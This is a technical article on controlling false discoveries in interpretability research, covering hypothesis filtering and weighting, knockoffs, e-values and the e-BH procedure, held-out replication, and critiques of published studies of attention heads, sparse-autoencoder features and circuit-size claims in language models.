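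Bourgon and colleagues tried this on the activity of 12,625 genes in 79 leukemia patients, comparing patients with and without a mutation. Dropping the genes that varied least across all patients increased the number of discoveries by up to 50%. Dropping the genes with the lowest average activity helped little, and reduced discoveries when it removed more than a quarter of the genes, because average readings were a poor guide to whether a gene was active. Dropping half of the genes at random roughly halved the discoveries. Researchers should also decide in advance how many genes to drop, because trying several cuts and keeping the one that yields the most discoveries is another selection.

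Some filters that look harmless make null features more likely to have small p-values. Bourgon and colleagues examined one that keeps a gene if its average activity is high in at least one of the two groups. Suppose a researcher similarly keeps SAE features whose average on either positive or negative reviews is at least two standard errors above a known baseline. A null feature usually passes because chance raised one of its averages, which also creates a difference between the groups. About 35% of the null features that pass would then have p-values below 0.05.

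By the same reasoning, a researcher who uses a sign-flip test on patching effects can filter by average absolute effect, because flipping signs changes the average effect but not the absolute sizes. The average absolute effect ignores direction, which makes it a valid filter but a poor estimate of the true effect. This filter would help little in the 1,024-head example, where all heads are about equally noisy, but it could remove many heads that barely affect the output on any prompt. Filtering SAE features by how often they are active is also safe with this test. A feature that is active on only three prompts can't get a sign-flip p-value below 1/8, so testing it only makes the p-value limits stricter for the other features.

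### Weighting components instead of dropping them

A filter either keeps a component or drops it, whereas hypothesis weighting gives each component a weight w and runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on p/w. The weights must average 1. If the researcher sets them without looking at the p-values, the usual guarantee still holds. Suppose earlier studies found most heads of a certain type in the middle layers. The researcher could give the 256 heads there a weight of 2.5 and the other 768 a weight of 0.5. The fifth head in the table, with a p-value of 0.00084, would then pass at 10% if it were in a middle layer.

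In *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing*, Ignatiadis and Huber (2017) give the theory for learning the weights from the data, an approach they introduced with colleagues in 2016. The researcher chooses a property that may predict which components have effects and divides the components into groups, called folds. The weights for each fold come only from the p-values in the other folds, so a component's p-value never influences that component's weight. In one genetic dataset, they tested 16 billion pairs of a variant and a region of the genome. Small p-values were much more common when the two were close together, so distance was a useful property for setting weights.

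The software guide *Introduction to Independent Hypothesis Weighting with the IHW Package* recommends checking a property by plotting the p-values separately for components with low, medium and high values of it. Each plot should be flat for large p-values, where most components are null. The guide shows that estimated effect size fails this check, for the same reason that filtering on the tested effect fails.

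Learning the weights this way is harder to justify for heads than for genes, because the proof requires the folds to be independent. Geneticists can put different chromosomes in different folds, but all of a model's heads are measured on the same prompts, and dividing them by layer doesn't make their errors independent. Learning the weights on separate prompts or another model is safer. *Chicdiff*, a tool for comparing the 3D structure of DNA in different cells, similarly learns its weights from a separate, random set of regions, because an earlier step has already selected the regions it tests.

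### What survived in a study of moral judgment

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used these corrections to look for heads involved in moral judgment in 14 open models. They took 73 pairs of phrases ending in "is morally", where one version described better conduct than the other. They patched each head's output from the better version into the worse one and measured how much the model's answer changed. For comparison, they used 32 pairs on neutral subjects such as the weather. They then used a permutation test, corrected for the number of heads, to check whether each head had a larger effect on the moral pairs than on the neutral ones.

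In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of 512 heads passed. Correction has little effect when so many heads pass, because the Benjamini-Hochberg p-value limit for 442 discoveries at 5% is 0.043, close to the uncorrected 0.05. Almost every head had a larger effect on the moral pairs, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large. Liga and colleagues therefore divided each head's effect on a pair by the total for all heads on that pair. After this change, between 20 and 107 heads per model remained significant. In 11 of the 14 models, the head that ranked first in the original test still ranked first and was significant, with q-values from 0.001 to 0.024. In the other three, its q-values were 0.10, 0.25 and 0.56.

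They then measured each model's ten top-ranked heads from the original test on new pairs, some moral and others about etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence. The heads' share of the total effect was the same for moral and non-moral pairs, with a ratio of 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Removing the heads typically weakened the models' preference for the better version by about a quarter, so they do matter, but they contribute to many kinds of judgment.

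The SAE features were a clearer example of how a significant difference can be given the wrong explanation. Between 37 and 222 features in each SAE passed a corrected test for responding more to moral pairs than to neutral ones. But most neutral phrases ended in "is typically" instead of "is morally". In one SAE for Llama-3.2-1B, changing the last word of the moral prompts to "typically" reduced the features' average activation from 0.150 to 0.007. Ending the neutral prompts in "morally" raised it from 0.001 to 0.096.

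## Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs and e-values

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs a valid p-value for every component, and the researcher must set the list of components and the number of prompts before seeing any results. Knockoffs remove the need for p-values. E-values, a different measure of evidence, let the researcher stop early, collect more prompts or add hypotheses after seeing results.

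Knockoffs are most useful when features are correlated. Suppose SAE feature A tracks whether a film review is positive, while feature B is often active alongside A but carries no further information about the review. B's activity will still differ between positive and negative reviews, and with enough reviews its p-value will be tiny. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses a stricter definition of a discovery, in which a feature is null if it adds no information about the label once all the other features are known. B is null by this definition, but p-values for this kind of null hypothesis are hard to calculate when there are many features, so the paper uses a different kind of comparison.

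### Testing each feature against a synthetic copy

The researcher generates a synthetic copy of every feature, called its knockoff, from the activations without using the labels. The copies must have the swap property, meaning that exchanging any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of the whole dataset unchanged. B's copy therefore has the same correlation with A as B does. Shuffling B's values among the reviews would destroy that correlation, and B would score higher than its shuffled copy even though B adds nothing to A.

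Next, the researcher fits one model that predicts the label from all the features and all the copies together. Each feature gets the statistic

W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its copy|.

A large positive W is evidence that the feature matters. If the feature is null, swapping it with its copy changes only the sign of W, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore gives an estimate, usually somewhat too high, of the number of null features with W at or above t. The knockoff+ rule picks the smallest cut-off t for which

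(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the target false discovery rate. Suppose ten features have W values of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −4:

| Cut-off t | W ≥ t | W ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 20% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2/5 = 40% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 33% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 29% |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 38% |

At a target of 20%, the rule selects the five features with W of 5 or more. Because of the 1 in the numerator, it selects either no features or at least 1/q of them, which is ten at a target of 10%. If only four components in a study are strong enough to find, knockoff+ at 10% will usually select none.

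Genome scans suit the knockoff method because neighbouring variants are strongly correlated. Candès and colleagues applied it to 377,749 variants in 4,913 people, some with Crohn's disease, a bowel disease. They grouped highly correlated variants, used a fifth of the people to choose a representative variant for each group, and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the same data. Each discovery is a group of variants, so it doesn't show which variant in the group matters.

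Knockoffs work for labels from outside the model, such as a reviewer's opinion, but not for the model's own output, as Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) explain in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*. A neural network's output is a fixed function of its inputs, and changing any input changes it at least slightly, so no input is ever null. Burns and colleagues instead test whether the output is surprising compared with what the model produces when they replace part of the input with a plausible alternative.

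### A knockoff study of sentiment features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to look for SAE features that carry information about sentiment in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film review sentences labeled positive or negative. Estimating the correlations among features requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features. This filter ignores the labels, so it doesn't bias the test, but it can discard informative features that are rarely active. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, knockoff+ selected 129 of the 512 features.

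The count is good evidence that many of these features are related to sentiment. For the rule to select 129 features, at most 11 can have had a W as far below zero as the selection threshold is above it. If all 512 features had been null, about as many would have fallen that far below zero as above it.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the copies, though, and these were drawn from a multivariate normal distribution, which SAE activations don't resemble. The feature with the third-highest W is never negative and is exactly zero on 95% of the inputs, while its copy is often negative and almost never exactly zero. The copies match the originals' averages and correlations but are easy to tell apart from them, so the swap property doesn't hold. A null feature might then score higher than its copy more than half the time, for example if it is zero exactly when some informative feature is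 zero, a pattern that correlation only partly captures.

It is hard to say how much this matters. Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, warn that error control with knockoffs depends heavily on how accurately the researcher has estimated the distribution of the features. Candès and colleagues found knockoffs more tolerant of estimation errors. They made normally distributed copies of real genetic variants, even though the variants take only the values 0, 1 and 2, and simulated a trait from variants they had chosen. The false discovery rate stayed near or below its target, even when they deliberately distorted the estimated correlations. The same check would be easy for SAE features. A researcher could keep the real activations, generate artificial labels from a few known features, and count how many of the selected features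 are wrong. Wen and colleagues also offer a method that avoids modelling the features. It replaces one feature at a time with a constant and measures how much worse the predictions become, but its guarantee holds only for large samples.

Several of Enkhbayar's conclusions are stronger than the method supports. One is that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". As with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the 10% limits the average share of false positives over repeated studies, not the share in this particular list.

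Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features represent noise or spurious correlations. Failing to select a feature doesn't show that it is null, since its signal may be weak. Even a null feature can track sentiment closely. For example, if two features carry exactly the same information about sentiment, both are null, because neither adds anything to the other.

Enkhbayar selects features by W, then cites the difference in W between the selected features and the rest as evidence of a clear separation. This is double dipping, because the two groups would differ in W even if W were pure noise. The average W of the selected features is reported as 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest, with a gap of 1.79 standard deviations between the groups. If all 512 values were noise from a normal distribution, taking the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2 and a gap of about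 2.7 standard deviations.

Null features have negative W values half the time, and the knockoff+ rule uses those values to count false discoveries. Strongly negative values therefore don't by themselves support the further claim that these features encode "actively misleading" patterns. If all 383 unselected features were null, about 190 of them should have negative values. In the study, 180 had values of zero or less.

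Finally, the 129 features are associated with the labels people gave the sentences. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this doesn't show that they cause anything the model does. Finding out whether the model uses them would require patching or steering.

### Measuring evidence as winnings from a bet

Ordinary p-values are not valid if the researcher keeps checking them to decide when to stop collecting data. Suppose a researcher tests a head with no effect after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, and stops as soon as a two-sided p-value is below 0.05. The test will produce a false positive about 19% of the time, instead of 5%.

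An e-value remains valid under this kind of checking. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, define it as a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One way to get an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that patching a head is equally likely to raise or lower the right answer's log-probability. The researcher starts with $1 and, on each new prompt, bets half of the current total at even odds that the log-probability will fall. Each fall multiplies the total by 1.5, and each rise halves it. After eight falls and two rises, the total is 1.5⁸ × 0.5² = $6.41, so the e-value is 6.41.

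If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, and no rule for when to stop can make them profitable on average. The probability that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks, so an e-value of 20 is enough to reject one null hypothesis at the 5% level at any time. An e-value of 3 isn't enough, but another team can continue from $3 with new prompts, whereas a p-value of 0.1 is hard to combine with later data that someone collected because of it. Prompts that share a template are not separate fair bets, so each bet should cover all the prompts from one template.

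### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas also adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their version, e-BH, follows the same steps, but it sorts K e-values from largest to smallest and requires the k-th largest to be at least K/(qk).

If there are R discoveries, each has an e-value of at least K/(qR), so 1/R is at most q/K times that e-value. Each null component among the discoveries adds 1/R to the share of false discoveries, so the total share is at most q/K times the sum of the null e-values. There are at most K null e-values, and each averages at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most q. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the e-values depend on one another, so the bound holds although all the heads share the same prompts.

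*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) extends the guarantee to studies where researchers use the results so far to decide which components get more data and when to stop. Each bet must still be fair given everything the researchers have seen about every component, and fresh prompts ensure this.

This flexibility costs some discoveries. For the top heads in the 1,024-head example, an e-value can be the number of times more probable the score would be if the true effect were 0.245 nats than if it were zero. At a target of 10%, the results are:

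| Rank | Score (nats) | E-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1,750,000 | 10,240 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 32,000 | 5,120 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 2,630 | 3,413 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 590 | 2,560 |

The procedure keeps two heads. The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure kept four, and the Benjamini-Yekutieli version, which also allows any dependence, would keep three. According to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), the actual false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below its target, so it misses real effects. If the distribution of null e-values is known, researchers can first multiply all the e-values by a constant. Wang and Ramdas report that factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in simple settings, and a factor of 1.3 would be just enough to add the third head.

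With e-values, the researcher can also screen components on the same data used to test them, discarding any for any reason, including their e-values, as long as K in the limits remains the original number. As with p-values, shortening the list this way does not make the correction milder. Ordinary p-values are therefore usually the better choice for a study with a fixed set of heads and a fixed number of prompts.

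### Finding the hypotheses during the study

Researchers often don't have a fixed list of hypotheses. They look at some results, think of a new hypothesis, test it and move on. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang et al., 2026) studies AI agents that work this way. The agents are language models that propose hypotheses, query a target model and report the patterns they find. Their hypotheses concern the target model's behaviour rather than its components, for example which dishes get longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents relied on their own judgment, without statistical tests, between 40% and 95% of the patterns they reported were false.

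Madras and colleagues first let the agents use half their questions to find patterns and the other half to test them, then applied e-BH. This reduced the false discovery rate to 2% or less on text tasks and to between 7% and 19% on image tasks, where the target was 10%. They suggest that some hypotheses were too vague to test properly. The number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average.

One reason for the loss is that e-BH needs a value for K before the study starts. An agent that might test 100 hypotheses has to use K = 100, and if it tests only 25, every limit is four times as high as necessary. Changing K to 25 afterwards would invalidate the proof, because the number tested may depend on the results.

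Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, makes the actual number of hypotheses usable by limiting what the results can influence. In each round, the agent chooses a hypothesis, sends a batch of new questions, and multiplies the hypothesis's e-value by the result. It stops testing a hypothesis when the e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds. In the strict version, the part of the system that chooses the next hypothesis receives only a coarse category for each e-value, such as "below 50", and not the target model's answers. The final number of hypotheses then reveals little about any single e-value. The remaining risk is that some null hypothesis reaches 50 by luck, which they estimate at about 3% per study.

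The researchers checked each discovery with 100 new questions. DISCO made about seven confirmed discoveries per run on both text and image tasks, compared with about four for a similar method that fixes K in advance. Almost none of DISCO's discoveries were false. A simpler rule did about as well on these tasks, though it counts any e-value above 10 as a discovery and doesn't correct for the number of hypotheses. That rule exceeded the target for false discoveries only in simulations where real patterns were rare. Model components are more like those simulations, since 98% of the heads in the 1,024-head example are null. A researcher who tests ideas about heads or SAE features as they come up therefore needs the correction.

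### Claims about how many heads are enough

Selection is harder to correct in a search for circuits, because a model has far more sets of heads than heads. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine claims of the form "some set of at most k heads suffices for this task". To test a set, they patch all its heads at once, replacing their outputs at the last token with those from a second prompt that has a different right answer. The patch succeeds if the model then ranks the second prompt's answer above the first's. A set suffices if its success rate over all prompt pairs exceeds a threshold, such as 90%.

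Researchers usually estimate the success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it exceeds the threshold. He and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong in ten training runs of Pythia-160M. They used four tasks with 1,000 prompt pairs each so that they could calculate every success rate exactly. A search proposed sets of heads based on the first 256 pairs. They then collected 855 claims that one head fewer would be enough, each false for every set the search had proposed.

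The search's own estimates supported 151 of these false claims, or 18%. Estimates from 100 newly sampled pairs supported false claims 12% of the time, and 38% of the time when the best set was at most two percentage points below the threshold. Using 2,000 pairs reduced these figures to 3.1% and 15%. Errors this frequent aren't surprising, because a set with a true success rate of 88% will exceed 90% on 100 pairs about 22% of the time, and testing several sets makes it more likely that at least one will exceed the threshold by chance.

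He and colleagues replace the estimate with a certificate based on e-values. They bet that each proposed set has a success rate above the threshold, average the e-values of all the sets, and accept the claim when the average reaches 20. In 171,000 simulated audits of the 855 false claims, the certificate accepted a false claim 163 times, or 0.10%, compared with the 5% that the guarantee allows.

Averaging the winnings across sets makes it practical to test many of them. With 100 proposed sets, a single good one can bring the average to 20 by reaching 2,000. Winnings grow exponentially with the number of prompts, so reaching 2,000 takes only about 2.5 times as many prompts as reaching 20.

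### The cost of a certificate

The number of interventions a certificate needs depends mainly on how far the best set's success rate μ lies above the threshold τ. He and colleagues prove that, at an error level α, the average number is at least

ln(1/α) / D, where D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)).

D measures how much information each intervention gives about whether the success rate is μ or only τ. For a small gap Δ = μ − τ, D is roughly Δ²/(2τ(1 − τ)), so the number of interventions needed grows as 1/Δ². At a threshold of 90% and an error level of 5%, the minimum is about 180 interventions if the best set succeeds 95% of the time, 1,300 at 92% and 5,200 at 91%. In the Pythia-160M audits, the typical number of interventions was 2.3 times the minimum.

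He and colleagues then tested 223 claims about seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of them. Before testing, they recorded each claim and predicted how many interventions it would take to certify. On one factual-recall task, a set of heads with a success rate of about 97% in a Qwen model took 100 interventions, while a set with a success rate of about 91% in a SmolLM2 model took 14,093. A pilot with thousands of prompt pairs had already picked out claims that were likely to hold, so the high proportion certified doesn't mean that claims about circuits are usually true. The more useful results are that every certified set also passed on separate validation prompts, and that the number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims.

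Showing that no smaller set is enough takes far more interventions, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set instead of finding one set that works. One of the Qwen models has 336 heads, so proving that two heads are never enough means rejecting 56,280 pairs. Two failures are enough evidence to reject a pair, since a set that succeeds 90% of the time would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time. Even so, testing every pair twice takes about 113,000 interventions, compared with between 100 and 201 to certify that three or four heads are enough on the model's three tasks. Ruling out all sets of three heads would take at least 12.5 million.

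For this reason, He and colleagues tested this kind of claim only for single heads and pairs. They could establish the exact size of the smallest sufficient set at the 90% threshold in six of 16 model-task combinations. A paper that reports that a task depends on a minimal circuit of five heads has usually shown only that five heads are enough and that its search found nothing smaller.

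## Confirming the winners on fresh data

A researcher can remove selection bias without any formula by measuring the winners again on prompts that played no part in choosing them. Before scoring anything, the researcher divides the prompts into a discovery set and a held-out set. The researcher screens every component on the discovery set, then fixes the list of winners, the intervention, the output measure and the expected direction of each effect. The researcher then intervenes on the winners using the held-out set and reports every effect, including any that have vanished.

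This works because the two sets have separate sampling errors. A head's discovery score is μ + ε₁ and its held-out score is μ + ε₂. Selection favours heads with a high ε₁, but ε₂ is independent of ε₁, so

E[held-out score | head selected] = μ.

The winners can come from a ranking, a cut-off or a hunch after browsing attention patterns, as long as the researcher chose them using only the discovery set. But splitting the data doesn't remove the screen's approximation error, so the held-out measurement should use direct patching.

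### What a split costs

Splitting the 100 prompts of the 1,024-head example in half raises the standard error from 0.07 to 0.10 nats. The best of the 1,000 null heads then reaches about 0.32 nats in the discovery half, up from 0.23 with all 100 prompts. To keep the number of null heads that pass at about two, the researcher has to raise the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.28 nats, which lowers the expected number of working heads that pass from about four to two and a half.

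| Winners | Expected number | Average discovery score | Average held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null heads | 2.1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Working heads | 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| All | 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The held-out averages are correct, but any single head's score still has a standard error of 0.10, so one null winner in 20 will score above 0.16 on the held-out half by chance.

Splitting is for prompts that come from a fixed benchmark or are written by hand. If a program generates the prompts, the researcher can screen on all 100, freeze the list of winners, and then generate new prompts for the confirmation. Measuring six winners on 1,000 new prompts takes 6,000 patched runs, compared with 102,400 for the screen, and reduces the standard error to 0.02.

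Even a modest second test removes most false winners. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens argue in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2007) that replication makes a finding more likely to be true. In the example, about a third of the heads that pass the original screen are null. If the researcher tests all the heads that passed on 100 new prompts and keeps those with p < 0.05, about 3.7 working heads and 0.1 null heads remain, so the share of null heads falls to about 3%.

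### Templates and names in both sets

A random split doesn't make the two sets independent if their prompts share templates. In the earlier case, 100 prompts came from 10 templates, and effects from the same template had a correlation of 0.2. A head whose effect averages zero over all possible templates will still have some average effect on these ten. A random split puts prompts from all ten templates in both halves, so that accidental effect appears in both.

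The best of 1,000 null heads would score about 0.43 nats in the discovery half and still average 0.24 in the held-out half. A researcher who ignores the templates would calculate a p-value of about 0.008 and call the head confirmed. Putting each template entirely in one half brings the expected held-out score back to zero, but it leaves only five templates in each half, which raises the standard error to 0.17. Writing more templates would reduce this error much more than adding prompts to the existing ones.

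Names, objects and source documents can leak between the screening data and the fresh data in the same way. If a head reacts to the token "Mary", its effect will seem to replicate on any fresh data that contains "Mary".

### Using both halves

In cross-fitting, the researcher selects heads on half A and measures them on half B, then repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two results. With five parts instead of two, the researcher selects on 80 prompts and measures on the other 20 in each round. Every prompt contributes to both selection and measurement, but never to both in the same round.

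The result estimates the average true effect of the winners that such a screen produces. It doesn't give one confirmed list, because each round usually selects somewhat different heads. Reporting only the heads on both lists brings the bias back, because those heads had to score highly in both halves, so neither score is held out. In the example, heads with a true effect of 0.20 that pass the 0.28 cut-off in both halves score 0.34 on average in each half.

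Geneticists developed another way to use all the data. In a two-stage scan, they measure every variant in some of the participants and only the promising variants in the rest. They can then test the second-stage data separately or combine the data from both stages. In *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006), Skol and colleagues argued for combining them. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains that the combined analysis uses the strength of each first-stage result, while a separate test uses only the fact that the variant passed the first stage.

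The researcher patches each of the 1,024 heads on 50 prompts, keeps the roughly 160 that score above 0.10, and patches those on the other 50. A surviving head passes if its average effect over all 100 prompts meets the Bonferroni limit for all 1,024 heads, 0.27 nats. This finds 2.4 working heads on average, as many as patching every head on all 100 prompts, with 58% of the runs. Testing the survivors on only the second 50 prompts, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of survivors, finds about 1.9 working heads even with the best first-stage cut-off.

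The combined score is still too high on average because it includes the discovery data. A sensible compromise is to use both halves to decide which heads have an effect, but only the held-out half to report how large the effects are.

### Lessons from candidate genes

Before genome scans became affordable, geneticists mostly tested candidate genes, whose known biology made a link to the disease plausible. *The Genetics of Major Depression* counts almost 200 genes tested for depression by 2013, with few robust findings. Pooling the studies didn't settle the disagreements. The review lists five meta-analyses of the same variant in the serotonin transporter gene, three with p-values below 0.05 and two without. In 2019, Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes with much more statistical power and found little evidence that any was related to depression, according to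 *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*.

A plausible story therefore did little to prevent false discoveries, even when many teams studied the same gene. Researchers who pick heads because their attention patterns look relevant face a similar risk.

*Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007) sets out standards from a working group convened by the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute. A replication should use independent data and a sample large enough to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect. It should study the same trait in a similar population and find an effect of similar size, in the same direction, for the same variant or a near-perfect stand-in. Researchers should explain why they chose the variants they followed up and report the results for all of them. The group also warned against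 splitting one well-powered study into two less conclusive ones.

Geneticists learned from experience to require that a replication test the same variant. Researchers first linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia in Irish families. Other European studies then reported confirming the link, but each found different risk variants. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by finding that head 6 in layer 9 mattered on the first set of prompts and head 7 on the second, then calling the layer's role confirmed. It would be no better to keep changing the output measure until head 6 passed again.

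Heller, Bogomolov and Benjamini (2014), in *Deciding whether follow-up studies have replicated findings in a preliminary large-scale omics study*, turned such standards into a number. The r-value of a finding is the lowest false discovery rate at which it counts as replicated. In a simple version, a study screens m components and follows up R of them, and each has a p-value p₁ from the screen and p₂ from the follow-up. The researcher calculates

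e = 2 × max(m·p₁, R·p₂),

sorts the components by e, and divides each e by its rank. If a lower-ranked component gets a smaller result, that result replaces it.

If all six heads listed in the Benjamini-Hochberg table had tiny p-values in the follow-up, the r-values would be 0.02 for the third head, 0.09 for the fourth and 0.34 for the fifth. No follow-up result could make the fifth head count as replicated at 10%, because its evidence from the screen is too weak for one of 1,024 candidates. That strictness makes sense for a claim that a head matters under two different conditions, such as two sets of templates. It is unnecessary for new prompts from the same distribution, because the true effect is the same in both sets of prompts and the held-out evidence is enough on its own.

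### An ablation study of GPT-2

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on a word-repetition task. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang made 200 such sequences and split them evenly into discovery and held-out sets before measuring any head. Each head's score was the drop in the log-probability of the correct word when that head was ablated. The five heads with the highest scores on the discovery set became the candidates.

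On the held-out half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474). The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind reached 0.412.

The rankings of all 144 heads in the two halves had a correlation of 0.974. If the scores themselves were correlated about as strongly, selection inflated the top scores by only around 3%. The held-out half therefore mainly showed that there was little bias to remove. But both halves used the same sentence pattern and pool of words, so the high correlation doesn't show that the ranking would hold for other kinds of copying.

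Huang then tested whether the heads matter specifically for copying, using addition problems as a comparison. The candidates' effect was 0.139 nats larger on copying than on addition, while the difference for random sets of heads averaged 0.011. About 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large as the candidates' (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the candidates' difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

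A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the second result. The random sets differ mostly because the heads themselves differ, so more examples wouldn't narrow their spread much. The candidates' advantage had also shrunk by more than half. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where an ablation can disturb almost everything that follows. Addition is also an awkward comparison task, because GPT-2 small got none of the problems right. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the same test did support specificity, with a difference of 0.492 nats and p = 0.001.

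The study's most useful warning is about an error that no split of the data would have caught. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. To ablate one head, a program must set that head's slice to zero before the mixing. The existing code Huang was auditing zeroed the slice after the mixing, which removes an arbitrary blend of all 12 heads. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Running that code on both halves of the data could have produced a stable ranking of the wrong quantity. Huang's code now tests that the intervention changes only the intended head's slice.

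### Separate prompts for each decision

A study with several rounds of selection needs more than two sets of prompts. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied a temporary stage in the training of Pythia models. During this stage, a model completing the sentence about Mary and John ranks "John", which already appears twice, above the correct answer, "Mary". They looked for heads that cause this mistake.

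They first replaced each head's output on a selection set and kept the heads whose replacement improved two measures of the model's preference. They ranked these heads on a separate validation set and froze the list. The replacement was each head's average output on sentences without a repeated name, taken from a third set. They measured the final effect on a fourth set, which shared no names or templates with the third.

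Replacing the frozen heads together strengthened all four models' preference for the right name, by 0.18 to 0.80 logits. The ranking step seems to have removed no heads, because the frozen lists are as long as the lists that survived the first screen, with 12 to 22 heads each. The final test therefore supports each group as a whole, but some heads in a group may contribute nothing, as with the previous-token heads in Xu's six-head group.

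Dahiya and Blondin also calculated how much the answer depends on the choice of templates. They computed one confidence interval by resampling only items (pairs of names), and another by resampling templates first and then items within each template. The table gives both intervals for their stricter measure, which requires the right name to gain on an unrelated third name as well as on the repeated one.

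| Model | Improvement (logits) | Interval from items | Interval from templates and items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.66 | 0.21 to 0.85 |
| Pythia 160M, retrained | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.18 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.23 | 0.15 to 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.35 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.40 |

All four results appear to differ from zero when only the items vary, but two could be zero when the templates vary too. The intervals that allow for both are wider but still rough, because each model's evaluation used only three or four templates.

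They had no held-out estimate for another claim. They identified the head that most suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained model by choosing the one whose replacement did the most damage, 2.66 logits in Pythia 160M. They call that figure "selection-conditioned" and rely instead on a different experiment. Copying the head's trained weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preferences in Pythia 160M, and 68% and 41% in the two larger models.

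### A threshold chosen outside the split

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, split their data to avoid double dipping. They looked for neurons that support true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. They used half the questions to select neurons and the other half for Bonferroni-corrected t-tests. Zeroing the neurons that passed lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA in all six models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 37 neurons reduced accuracy from 62% to 43%, while zeroing 37 random neurons made no difference.

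The split protects the t-tests, but the accuracy results are less secure. Li and colleagues selected neurons using a threshold, which they adjusted for each model until removing the neurons noticeably changed performance. The final thresholds range from 1% to 25%. The neurons were therefore chosen partly for the effect that the accuracy results are meant to demonstrate. Li and colleagues also don't say that they measured accuracy only on held-out questions. Their significance test compares ten repetitions that change the order of the answers, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary with new questions.

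The better evidence comes from two other question sets, TriviaQA and MMLU. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, though some drops were under one percentage point. The largest drop was for OLMo-2-7B on MMLU, from 51% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Li and colleagues warn that removing too many neurons damages a model's ability to follow instructions, and they removed 655 from OLMo-2-7B. Results from removing random neurons, tested on the same two question sets, would have helped to distinguish lost truthfulness from general damage.

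It would be safer to choose the threshold on the discovery half too, because any choice that depends on the results, such as the threshold, layer or prompt wording, is part of the selection.

### New templates, training runs and models

A head that passes on fresh prompts is confirmed only for prompts of that kind. Replication tests the head under different conditions, and the meaning of a failure depends on which condition changed.

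| What is new | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Prompts from the same templates | The winner was noise, or much weaker than its score |
| Templates or subject matter | The effect is real but depends on the wording or subject |
| Training run of the same model | The component's role is specific to one run |
| Model | Other models do the task differently |

These readings assume the new test had enough prompts to detect the effect. Running the tests in this order makes sense because each takes more work than the last, and a failure is hard to interpret without a pass on the easier tests.

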